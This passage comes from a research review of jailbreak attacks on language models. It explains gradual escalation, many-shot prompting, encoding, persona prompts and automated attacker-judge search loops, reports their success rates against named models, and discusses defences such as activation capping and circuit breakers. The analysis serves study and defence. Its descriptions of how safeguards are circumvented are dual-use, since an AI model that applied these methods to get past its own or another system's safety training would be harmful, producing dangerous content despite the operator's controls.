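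More recent models vary widely on this test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unsafe answers to 9.2% of the rewritten prompts, GPT-5.4 to 30.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 73.2%. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 gave no unsafe answers to requests about weapons of mass destruction, though judging from the percentages, each model apparently received only about 45 such prompts. Unusual framing still works against some leading models, but developers can evidently do a great deal to prevent this. Outsiders cannot easily check the group's results on stories, because *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) withholds the prompts and outputs to limit misuse and offers access case by case.

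### Gradual escalation

Escalation spreads a request over several messages, none of which needs to look harmful. It exploits the model's tendency to stay consistent with the conversation, especially its own earlier replies. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) of Microsoft named their version Crescendo. They first ran it by hand, then built a tool in which GPT-4 conducts the conversation for up to ten rounds and withdraws questions that the target model refuses.

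They ran the tool ten times on each of 50 harmful requests. On average, 56.2% of runs succeeded against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. The higher figures of 98% and 100% are the shares of requests for which at least one of the ten runs succeeded. PAIR, the attack in which one model revises prompts for another, averaged 40.0% and 33.0% in the same comparison. GPT-4 judged the results, and a second GPT-4 judge could overturn verdicts that looked illogical. The first judge sometimes acknowledged that a response completed the task but didn't count it as a success because it broke safety rules.

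The judges assessed whether a response completed its task. This criterion is adequate for a misleading article about climate change but not for a drug recipe, both of which were among the test tasks. In the manual tests, Crescendo worked on nearly all tasks with every model tried, including Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B, within four attempts.

A small experiment on Llama 2 70B shows how the earlier messages contribute. The researchers tried only to make the model use a swear word, and measured the probability that its reply would open with agreement. That probability was 99.9% after two preparatory messages and 17.3% without the first of them. It fell below 1% when the user's last message referred to the word explicitly instead of referring back to what the model had written. The meaning that a filter on the user's messages would look for was therefore in the model's own text. The experiment covers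 one mild example and only the opening of one reply, so it is evidence only about steering.

Withdrawing refused questions probably also helps the attack, since the mixture theory of Wolf and colleagues implies that earlier refusals make later ones more likely. Jordan cites an observational study by Singhania and colleagues (2025) that fits this prediction. In their multi-turn tests, attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal. Part of that drop may be due to harder requests, which are likely to be refused both at first and later.

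Safety data made of short exchanges does little to prepare a model for conversations that escalate gradually. A typical example pairs one harmful request with one refusal, whereas an escalating conversation may contain no message that resembles such a request. A model that refused every innocent question that could lead to a harmful one would be useless for topics such as the history of warfare, so it has to learn when a whole conversation has gone too far. Russinovich and colleagues note that a suitable dataset is hard to build because each message in the attack depends on the target's last reply. A conversation recorded with one model may make no sense with another, or with the same model after further training. They suggest generating the conversations automatically against the model under test. Two years later, *THRD* (2026) describes long conversations getting past safety mechanisms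 that are still designed mainly for single turns.

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, compared experienced human testers with automated attacks on four research defences, all built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The testers had up to 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful requests. They succeeded on 70.4% of requests against one defence, CYGNET, whose developers had reported 0% for earlier automated attacks. Against the other three, the human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks. Successful human attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

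Verification was unusually thorough, as the tester, another person and finally a GPT-4o classifier all had to accept an answer as harmful. The results are therefore evidence of more than a change in the model's tone. About 92% of the successes took more than one turn, but this doesn't show that the extra turns explain the results. The study had no group of human testers limited to a single message, and skilled people may be better attackers than the automated methods of 2024. The testers were less successful at recovering biosecurity knowledge that researchers had tried to remove from a model, even without the time limit. Li and colleagues suspect that such attacks need expertise in the subject, which their testers lacked.

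Automated escalation also beat one of these defences, circuit breakers, which aim to interrupt harmful processing inside the network. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), a scoring model classified 54.2% of Crescendo attacks on a protected model as successful. The scoring model did not always apply the researchers' definition of success, so they carried out and checked five attacks by hand. These checks confirm that escalation can succeed against circuit breakers, but the true success rate remains uncertain.

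For newer models, the closest evidence is the commitment condition of Meincke and colleagues, in which compliance rose from 47% to 83% after the model had answered an easier question of the same kind. Jordan tested the same three models and six others, and found that asking a harmless factual question first lowered compliance on all nine, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. The two studies used very different requests, but together they suggest that friendly conversation alone does not raise compliance, and that the earlier answer has to resemble the forbidden one.

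### Long runs of examples

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. *Many-shot jailbreaking* exploits this by filling the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant grants harmful requests. Anil and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that the effect grows with the number of examples according to a power law, up to hundreds of examples. If *p* is the probability that the model assigns to a harmful answer after *n* examples, then roughly

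−log *p* = *C* × *n*^(−*a*)

where *C* and *a* are positive constants that depend on the model and the task. The left-hand side is a measure of how surprising the answer is to the model, and it shrinks by the same factor each time *n* doubles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *C* is 8 and *a* is 0.5.

| Examples in the prompt | −log *p* | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
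| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 64 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 60.7% |

An attack that looks ineffective with a handful of examples can therefore work with a few hundred. This may be one reason placing examples before the request had so little effect in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. The returns from adding examples also diminish much faster than in the worked example of the mixture theory, as one would expect if repetitive examples have less effect.

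According to co-author Rylan Schaeffer, fine-tuning the model against the attack raised the number of examples needed but didn't change the scaling. In the formula, training increases *C* and leaves *a* unchanged. If *C* doubled to 16 in the invented case, the attacker would need 1,024 examples instead of 256 for the same result. Harmless tasks often follow the same law, so removing the effect might also damage the model's ability to learn from examples. Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

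The power law describes how likely a given harmful answer becomes, which is a measure of steering. The researchers also counted harmful responses directly, and report that Claude 2.0 insulted users and gave instructions for building weapons. Russinovich and colleagues independently tested the attack on GPT-4, using 100 examples. It succeeded in 37.0% of runs on average, and at least once in ten runs for 86% of requests. The original number of examples came to about 33,000 tokens, so they had to use a version of GPT-4 with a larger context window (the amount of text a model can read at once). All of these models are now old. A larger context window lets the attacker include more examples, but hundreds of fake exchanges are easy to notice, and the developer can screen or alter the prompt before the model reads it.

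### Translation and encoding

Translating or encoding a request changes the language or symbols that express it but keeps its meaning. Both are standard cases of mismatched generalisation. Sorokoletova and colleagues regard requests written as poetry, ASCII art or scientific jargon as further instances of the same failure.

This kind of attack shows most clearly why a missing refusal should not count as a success. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, translation's success rate fell from 96% to under 3% once the judge checked for useful content. The attack produces something useful only if the model understands the disguised request, answers it competently and still fails to refuse. Early models often failed to understand the request, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with the encoded requests used by Wei and colleagues.

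Stronger models remove that obstacle, and tests by Zhu and colleagues suggest that garbled answers offer less protection than they did in 2023. Standard encodings are still easier to defend against than verse, because ordinary software can decode the text before it reaches a classifier.

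## Experiments on persona prompts

A user who wants the sauce recipe could tell the restaurant's assistant to play a chef who obeys no rules. The best-known prompt of this type is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which *Objective Matters* (2026) describes as a fictional persona that claims unrestricted capabilities. The user could instead give the assistant a long description of the retired founder to play, including a grudge against the new owners, without mentioning rules. Giving away the recipe would then be in character. The user could also leave the assistant's character unchanged and pose as someone else, such as a new cook.

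DAN prompts are easier to defend against than detailed characters or invented users. Their wording makes their purpose obvious, and collections of them have circulated on forums, so developers can train a model to refuse them. A detailed character looks much more like ordinary fiction, and an invented user like an ordinary introduction.

### Characters written by another model

Automated work on detailed characters began with Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*. They listed 43 categories of content that providers prohibit and wrote one request for each. GPT-4 then invented characters likely to comply and wrote prompts assigning those characters to the target model. With five characters per request, three prompts per character and three responses per prompt, the test produced

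43 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 1,935 responses

from each target model.

| Model | Harmful responses without a persona | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

These are shares of individual responses, so repeated tries do not inflate them. GPT-4 was also the judge, and it probably undercounted harmful responses. Among 300 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, 91% of those the judge flagged were harmful, but it missed about a third of the harmful ones. If those error rates held throughout, the true share of harmful responses from GPT-4 would be nearer 59%.

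The low starting rates are harder to interpret. The paper describes the increase for GPT-4 as 185-fold, but the starting rate of 0.23% is two responses out of 860. Several of the published requests are also innocuous by themselves. One asks about the roles of men and women in society, which a model can answer harmlessly without refusing, but a model playing a bigot will give a bigoted answer. Part of the rise therefore reflects how well the models played their personas rather than how often they stopped refusing. The attack worked best on this type of content, averaging 96% for xenophobia and 81% for sexism across the three models. Shah and colleagues also obtained practical instructions for serious crimes, but these came from selected conversations in which a person improved the automated prompts.

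At least one commercial developer has apparently since learned to block these persona prompts. Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, could not reproduce the attack because the model consistently flagged the prompts as violations of its usage policy. But the prompts still worked on three open-weight models released after the original paper, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested these models with 1,100 combinations of persona and question from the same dataset and got harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the personas.

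Collu and colleagues had more success with longer biographies and conversations of several messages. They obtained dangerous information for 39 of 40 requests from GPT-4o-mini and for all 40 from GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Merely naming a notorious dictator or drug lord did not work, which fits the mixture theorem's prediction that a detailed persona should work better than a bare label. The test did not isolate the effect of the biography, because the conversations also built up gradually and phrased the request in the character's style, and either could have helped. The judge checked whether each answer contained dangerous information and a warning, but not whether the information was correct.

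### Fewer refusals without more harm

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, looked for a single persona that would work with any request. They started with 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films, then used a genetic algorithm to repeatedly combine and vary them, keeping those that produced the fewest refusals.

The researchers then tested the winning personas on 520 requests from AdvBench, allowing one response per request. A classifier counted refusals, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was harmful and rated its harmfulness from 1 (none) to 5. The persuasion attack in the table is from Zeng and colleagues.

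| Model and prompt | Refused | Judged harmful | Average harm rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, plain request | 98.7% | 4.8% | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini, persona | 1.3% | 5.0% | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini, persuasion | 59.8% | 48.1% | 3.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini, persuasion and persona | 0.8% | 68.1% | 3.13 |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 99.2% | 3.7% | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o, persona | 0.8% | 4.4% | 1.42 |
| GPT-4o, persuasion | 57.7% | 54.6% | 3.30 |
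| GPT-4o, persuasion and persona | 0.8% | 71.2% | 3.14 |

The persona almost eliminated refusals but barely increased harmful answers. Most replies neither refused nor provided the requested content, so counting refusals alone would have made the attack look nearly perfect.

Adding the persona to persuasion raised the success rate by 20 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 17 on GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona weakens refusal, which makes the other attack more likely to succeed. They may be right, but the average harm rating hardly changed on GPT-4o-mini and fell on GPT-4o, so many of the additional successes may have been only mildly harmful.

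The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was also inconsistent. On TrustLLM, a second set of requests, it judged 43.1% of GPT-4o's responses to an older attack called GPTFuzzer to be harmful, but its average harm rating was 1.34. If it had rated every response it judged harmful at least 2, the average would have been at least 1.43, so it must have given some of them the lowest possible rating.

The paper summarises its results as a 50–70% cut in refusals and a 10–20% gain in success when personas are combined with other attacks. The 50–70% range best describes personas transferred between models. The persona evolved on GPT-4o-mini lowered refusals of TrustLLM requests by 72 percentage points on GPT-4o and 50 on Qwen2.5-14B, but by only 19 on Llama 3.1 8B. The 10–20% gain also has exceptions, since adding a persona to GPTFuzzer slightly lowered its success on GPT-4o, to 40.7%.

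When personas were selected for judged success instead of the absence of refusals, the best one for GPT-4o-mini raised success on TrustLLM from 22.5% to 45.1% by itself, but it no longer improved the persuasion attack. So a persona optimised for success can work as an attack on its own, at least on requests the model already answers fairly often.

### Invented users in an automated search

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, May 2026) describes PCAP, an extension of TAP. TAP is a search in which one model writes prompts, another scores the target's responses, and the best prompts go forward for revision. PCAP runs several of these searches in parallel, each from the point of view of a different invented user, such as a student or a doctor. It also gives the attacking model short descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, called strategy cards.

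The test used 50 AdvBench requests on GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. PCAP had six personas with two strategies each.

| Attacking model | TAP success | Queries per request | PCAP success | Queries per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% | 56 | 97.3% | 90 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% | 37 | 98.7% | 169 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% | 69 | 98.0% | 136 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% | 30 | 100% | 88 |
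| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% | 53 | 99.3% | 99 |

The personas contributed little to the headline rise from 57% to 97% in the first row. When Morasso and colleagues gave TAP the strategy cards without personas, its success rate rose by 34.7 points, compared with PCAP's total gain of 39.6 points. With Granite 3.3 8B as the attacker, the cards accounted for 7.3 of the 10 points gained. Adding personas without the cards mainly produced more successful prompts per request, which is useful for collecting training data but matters less to an attacker who needs only one.

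Running six searches also gives PCAP six chances to succeed. If each search succeeded independently on 57.7% of requests, at least one would succeed on 1 − (1 − 0.577)⁶, or about 99%. This overstates the effect because real searches tend to fail on the same difficult requests, but a fair comparison would still have given TAP six searches. A version of PCAP that discarded near-duplicate prompts succeeded on 94.6% of requests with an average of 62 queries, close to TAP's 56. That suggests a more efficient search, although this version could still use far more queries than TAP on a difficult request.

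GPT-OSS 120B was both the target and the judge. Its verdicts agreed with one human annotator's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but the judge is not precise enough to distinguish 97% from 99%.

Morasso and colleagues then fine-tuned three small chat models on 300 of the successful prompts, paired with refusals that named the technique. They tested the models on 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests and measured recall, the share of harmful requests that the chat model itself refused. In the result quoted in the paper's abstract, recall rose from 0.36 to 0.99. Of the requests that the trained models refused, 94–97% were harmful.

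The trained models did less well against a new round of PCAP attacks than on the fixed requests. When Granite 3.3 8B attacked a trained copy of itself, the success rate fell from 100% to 33.7% and the average number of queries rose from 85 to 433. Llama 3.1 8B became only marginally harder to break, despite its near-perfect recall on the fixed requests. Scores on fixed prompts predicted performance against an adaptive attacker poorly, as they did for the prompt injection defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

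### Whether a persona is enough on its own

The results so far tend to support the view in *AI Security Leaderboard* that a persona is an amplifier. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, the persona alone added almost nothing to judged success, and in PCAP most of the gain came from the strategy cards. The main evidence against this view is that personas from Shah and colleagues' dataset had a high success rate on open-weight models. However, some of the questions used become harmful only when a character answers them, so the results are better evidence about offensive opinions than about technical help.

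*PersonaHate* (2026) tested several commercial models while collecting examples of hate speech for training detectors. It sent each model 3,400 prompts with a persona and 3,400 without. The personas reduced the refusal rate from 96.2% to 29.5% on GPT-4o-mini, but only from 100% to 79.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 100% to 87.7% on Claude 3 Haiku. The study detected refusals by keyword, so even the smaller reductions may partly reflect evasive answers that it didn't count as refusals.

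Personas can also make a model refuse more. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona initially answered more harmful requests than the same models without one, but also refused more harmless requests. As the conversations continued, the models with personas refused more of the harmful requests, and the gap between them and the models without personas narrowed. In conversations centred on the persona itself, they also refused more and more harmless requests.

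A persona alone may therefore now achieve little against the strongest models, but none of these studies tested that directly. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku are small models from 2024, and GPT-OSS 120B is far behind the leading models of late 2026. A proper test would send the same dangerous requests to a current leading model with and without a persona, use no other technique, and judge whether the answers were useful.

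### What changes inside the model

Researchers can look for the cause of persona effects in a model's activations. These experiments require white-box access, so they explain persona attacks but do not show what someone could do with only a chat window.

*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tests how descriptions of an invented user affect Llama 2 13B's responses to harmful requests. The experiment used 100 AdvBench requests, reworded to be less blatant. Without any description of the user, the model answered, or showed willingness to answer, 39% of them. Most of the roughly 100 statements of identity placed before the requests reduced that rate. Only describing the user as curious raised it significantly; claims to be altruistic or law-abiding did not. Ghandeharioun and colleagues speculate that the model is more sceptical of users who claim good qualities than of users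 who admit to bad ones.

Changing the activations directly worked much better. The researchers computed a direction associated with a selfish user and subtracted it while the model processed the request, which raised the response rate to 52%. Subtracting a direction for refusal raised the rate by only 7.7% in relative terms, compared with about 35% for the selfish direction.

To find out why, the researchers inserted some of the altered activations into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe the user's motives. The descriptions became more charitable. For a request for misinformation about current events, for instance, the model described someone writing a fictional study to encourage critical thinking. This is decent evidence that the model's representation of the user affects refusal, but the measurements are noisy. Human raters agreed only modestly on which responses were harmful,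 and the automated judge counted a response as an answer even if it only expressed willingness to help.

A user's history may be more convincing to a model than a self-description. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested assistants that remember earlier conversations. Harmful requests succeeded more often when they were phrased to suit the remembered user, but this phrasing made little difference when the model had no memory of the user. The effect was strongest for emotionally sensitive or highly dependent users and weakest for a user who mostly discussed daily routines.

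The study of the model's own character uses similar tools. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain description of a trait, and takes a difference of averages:

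persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Adding the vector to a model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers can also monitor whether training or conversation has changed the model's character by measuring how far its activations point along the vector.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied how a compliant persona interferes with refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a vector for compliance reduced the refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing that vector's component from the activations late in processing restored the rate to 96.8%, while removing a random component had no effect. Strengthening refusal early in processing did not help. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a signal to refuse, but the compliant persona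 keeps it from reaching the output.

As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the drop in refusals did not produce an equal rise in useful answers. More than half of the altered model's responses were incoherent or otherwise degraded, and only 7% counted as successes under the StrongREJECT criteria. The experiment used two small models, and adding a vector is a cruder intervention than writing a persona.

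A written persona alone may not change the active character. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a prompt assigning an evil persona produced no compliance with the most harmful requests. When the researchers also steered the activations, compliance reached 95%, compared with 45% for the same steering without the evil persona. This is consistent with the view of personas as amplifiers, although a black-box attacker cannot steer activations.

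### Keeping a model in its default character

Lu and colleagues, in work conducted partly through Anthropic's fellowship programme, mapped the default assistant's position among other characters. They prompted three open-weight models to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. They then defined an *assistant axis*:

assistant axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations across the roles

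Consultants and analysts lie near the assistant's end of the axis, and bards and ghosts lie near the other. When Lu and colleagues asked Qwen 3 32B to play a role and then made a harmful request, the model complied more often if the role had moved it further from the assistant. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, because distance explains only part of the effect. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

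Lu and colleagues proposed *activation capping*, which keeps a model from moving too far along the axis. If *h* is the activations at one layer of the network, *v* the direction of the axis and *τ* a chosen minimum, the rule is

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far *h* points towards the assistant. Suppose *τ* is 5 and *v* has length 1. At a value of 7, the minimum in the formula is 0 and nothing changes. At a value of 2, it is −3, so the rule adds 3*v* and brings the value up to 5.

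Capping several layers at once reduced harmful responses to the personas from Shah and colleagues' dataset by nearly 60% on Qwen and Llama, though Anthropic reports roughly 50% in its summary. The models performed about as well as before on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. Harmful response rates started at 65–88%, so a 60% reduction would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks working. The method must run inside the model, so only the model's operator can apply it. Lu and colleagues did not test it on a frontier model.

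Strengthening refusal may stop more role-play attacks when combined with suppressing the persona. In a test reported in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), these attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time after researchers amplified refusal alone, 79.5% after they suppressed the persona alone, and 17.5% after they did both. The combination did not increase refusals of harmless but provocative requests. The paper's explanation applies mainly to networks built differently from the transformers behind most chat models, so the combination may help less outside those networks.

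Developers can also use personas as a defense without changing activations. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that telling a model to act as a safety monitor raised its refusal rate on jailbreak prompts from 53.2% to 70.9%. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) notes that earlier attempts with positive personas gave only limited protection, and proposes training a safe role into the model's parameters instead.

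### The cost to legitimate role-play

Lu and colleagues did not measure how capping affects fiction. Their map gives reason for concern, because theatrical characters are far from the assistant and requests for a particular authorial voice tend to move models away from it. In one example, though, the capped Qwen still played a shady information broker while refusing unethical requests or suggesting lawful alternatives. A novelist could use such a character in some scenes, but probably not in scenes where the broker commits a crime.

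Current safety training seems to make language models less convincing when they play villains. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 characters, divided equally among four moral levels. A judge model deducted points whenever the portrayal didn't match the character's described traits. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with the steepest drop between flawed but good characters and selfish ones. The models often replaced subtle manipulation with open aggression.

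Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training and report that highly safety-aligned models did particularly badly. Their comparison can't establish the cause, because villains may be harder to write for other reasons and the models differ in many ways besides safety. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) gives more direct support. It found that alignment after supervised fine-tuning substantially widened the gap between moral and immoral characters by suppressing words needed to portray immoral ones.

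A model can play a villain well without providing dangerous information. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) tests a game antagonist who must stay threatening during fictional conflict, respond at once if the player signals real distress, and never express hatred of real groups. Slipping into the helpful assistant's voice and ignoring the player's signal both count as failures. A defence that makes every character more like the assistant would tend to cause the first failure while preventing the second.

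*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks* instead selectively restores the suppressed traits while the model writes, without further training, and reports a much smaller gap between moral and immoral characters. But its safety check examined individual lines of dialogue, so it could not detect a villain who gradually persuades the user over a long conversation.

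## Benchmarks that compare attacks, and attacks run by other models

PCAP, which searches for prompts written from the viewpoint of invented users, is one of many attacks carried out mostly by a language model. Automation lets researchers send thousands of requests to many models and compare attacks under the same rules. It also lets someone with little skill run a competent attack.

### How one model attacks another

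The usual design has three roles. An attacker model receives the harmful request and writes a prompt meant to get it answered. The target model replies, and a judge model scores the reply. The attacker reads the reply and the score before writing its next prompt. If the restaurant's assistant refused to give out the sauce recipe because it is a trade secret, the attacker might next pose as a customer worried about an allergy. The loop ends when a reply scores highly enough or the budget runs out.

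PAIR, which Chao and colleagues published in 2023, follows one line of revisions in this way. They aimed to use few attempts, as their title, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, indicates. TAP, the search that PCAP extends, was published by Mehrotra and colleagues the same year. It grows a tree of prompts instead, which keeps a few alternatives open because a single line of revisions can get stuck on a bad idea.

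Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the attacks modest budgets. TAP wrote three variants of each surviving prompt and kept the best four, down to a depth of three levels. PAIR ran in eight parallel streams of up to 12 rounds, so it could send at most 96 prompts per request. Because a safety-trained attacker model might refuse to take part, Franco used open-weight models with no refusal training in effect and ran them locally.

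Best-of-N makes small random changes to the surface of the request, sends the altered versions one after another and stops when a reply passes the judge. It uses no attacker model, and failed replies don't influence later versions, so the method depends entirely on the response budget.

### Thirteen attacks on ten models

The survey *SoK* benchmarks 13 attacks on ten models, using requests from the HarmBench collection. The table gives results for eight of the attacks and five of the models. ReNeLLM rewords a request and embeds it in an innocent-looking task, CodeAttack presents it as programming work, and ActorBreaker spreads it over a conversation. GPTFuzzer varies ready-made jailbreak prompts.

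| Attack | GPT-3.5 | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 83.0% | 81.0% | 27.0% | 79.5% | 68.5% |
| ActorBreaker | 70.0% | 64.5% | 25.0% | 35.5% | 53.0% |
| CodeAttack | 49.5% | 80.0% | 28.0% | 40.0% | 33.0% |
| PAIR | 67.5% | 80.0% | 54.5% | 14.0% | 16.5% |
| Persuasion | 62.5% | 66.0% | 33.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 92.5% | 56.0% | 64.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
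| LAA (guided by token probabilities) | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Best-of-N | 42.5% | 10.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Average of all 13 attacks | 59.2% | 61.8% | 23.6% | 23.2% | 16.8% |

GPTFuzzer's success rate collapsed on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini, as one would expect if their developers had trained them on well-known templates. Attacks that disguise the task or spread it over several turns succeeded much more often on these two models, at rates of 33% to 80%. This pattern didn't hold for every model. GPTFuzzer still worked on more than half of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and ReNeLLM failed completely on Qwen2.5-Max.

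Xu and colleagues write that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini both average about 17%, but Claude's 13 rates in their table average 23.2%. They also describe a large gap between earlier models and those of 2025, although Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, has a higher average than GPT-3.5.

Newer models might have done well only because their training data contained HarmBench, which had been public since early 2024. Xu and colleagues tested this with two further experiments and concluded that exposure to HarmBench could not explain the whole improvement. All ten models are now old, so the benchmark is more useful for the trend across kinds of attack than for any single rate.

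The benchmark's main results have no row for the plain request, so they don't show how much of each rate the attack added. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* makes that comparison for some of the same attacks, using 100 requests and the HarmBench judge. It gave the plain request and every attack in a group the same number of queries.

Simply repeating the unaltered request worked surprisingly well. With up to 80 attempts each, it succeeded for 67% of requests on GPT-3.5, compared with 59% for persuasion with the same budget. On Claude Sonnet 4, repetition succeeded for 9%, compared with 17% for TAP, 12% for ReNeLLM, 3% for persuasion and 1% for GPTFuzzer. The best disguise attack reached 60% on Claude Sonnet 4 with 36 queries, compared with 6% for repetition with the same number. Disguise therefore keeps its advantage over other methods in a fair comparison, but much of the apparent success of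 persuasion and templates may come from repeated attempts.

The same study tested three famous persona prompts, including DAN, with five queries per request. The personas succeeded on none of the requests to GPT-4o and at most 1% of those to Claude Sonnet 4, whereas asking without a persona succeeded on 7% and 5%. The personas therefore made both models harder to jailbreak, as one would expect if the developers had trained the models to refuse such well-known prompts.

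### Transfer, cost and reliability

An attacker may prepare prompts on one model and use them on another. Xu and colleagues measured this with the ratio

transfer ratio = success rate on the new model / success rate on the original model

PAIR's ratio averaged 1.34, so its prompts worked better on models they were not written for. This can happen because a prompt that fails against a well-trained model can succeed against a weaker one. The original models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the new ones were fairly small open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B). In absolute terms, LAA's prompts transferred best, at 43.4%, followed by persuasion at 35.8%. Best-of-N's reached only 4.1%, presumably because a random change that works on one model has no particular effect on another. These results don't show how well prompts transfer from a small open model to a guarded commercial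 one, which is the direction that matters most to an outsider.

They also calculated how evenly an attack's success is spread over different models. If *αᵢ* is its success rate on model *i*, the index is

Σᵢ (*αᵢ* / Σⱼ *αⱼ*)²

With ten models, an attack that works equally well on all of them scores 0.1, and one that works on a single model scores 1. LAA scored 0.16, about what an attack would get if it worked equally well on six models and never on the other four. Its actual success rate was at least 91% on six models and at most 5% on the rest. ActorBreaker and CodeAttack each scored 0.11. The index measures only how evenly success is spread across models, so an attack that succeeded 1% of the time on every model would get the best possible score.

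Token use per request on Llama 3 8B varied by a factor of about 500. CodeAttack used about 890 tokens, persuasion 13,800, Best-of-N 28,800, PAIR 74,200, ActorBreaker 81,800 and LAA 444,000. Best-of-N used less than half as many tokens as PAIR, so its last place in the benchmark may partly reflect a low token limit. The attacks that used the fewest tokens don't need a search or a conversation with the target, but CodeAttack's average success rate (54.6%) was still higher than PAIR's (50.2%).

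To measure reliability, Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts with each attack for each of 12 questions. Their scores match the standard deviation of the ten outcomes, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. If a share *p* of the prompts succeed, that is

√(*p*(1 − *p*))

which is 0.5 when half succeed and 0 when all succeed. ReNeLLM averaged 0.44, PAIR 0.31 and LAA 0.03. Xu and colleagues read a low score as a sign of a dependable attack, but the formula also gives 0 when every prompt fails. Best-of-N, for example, scored a respectable 0.16, perhaps because it usually failed. The high score for ReNeLLM is more informative. It is what one would see if about a quarter, or about three quarters, of the prompts for a typical question worked, so anyone using the attack would benefit a great deal from a second and third try.

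### Five defences, and combinations of others

Xu and colleagues tested five defences on two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They report the relative reduction in attack success:

reduction = (success rate without the defence − success rate with it) / success rate without it

A large reduction can still leave many attacks successful. PAIR succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Mistral, so a relative reduction of 46.5% would lower that to 42.5%. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Mistral and the second is for Llama.

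| Defence | How it works | PAIR | Persuasion | ReNeLLM | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfReminder | Adds safety reminders to the system prompt | 15%, 78% | 1%, 94% | 37%, 79% | 15%, 62% |
| Llama Guard | Screens prompts with a separate model | 25%, 0% | 33%, 36% | 59%, 27% | 21%, 52% |
| Hidden State Guard | Screens prompts by a model's internal states | 96%, 97% | 100%, 100% | 99%, 100% | 32%, 46% |
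| Aligner | Rewrites the answer | 12%, 15% | 2%, 33% | 32%, 58% | 65%, 2% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to interrupt harmful processing | 47%, 76% | 68%, 96% | 69%, 61% | 63%, 24% |

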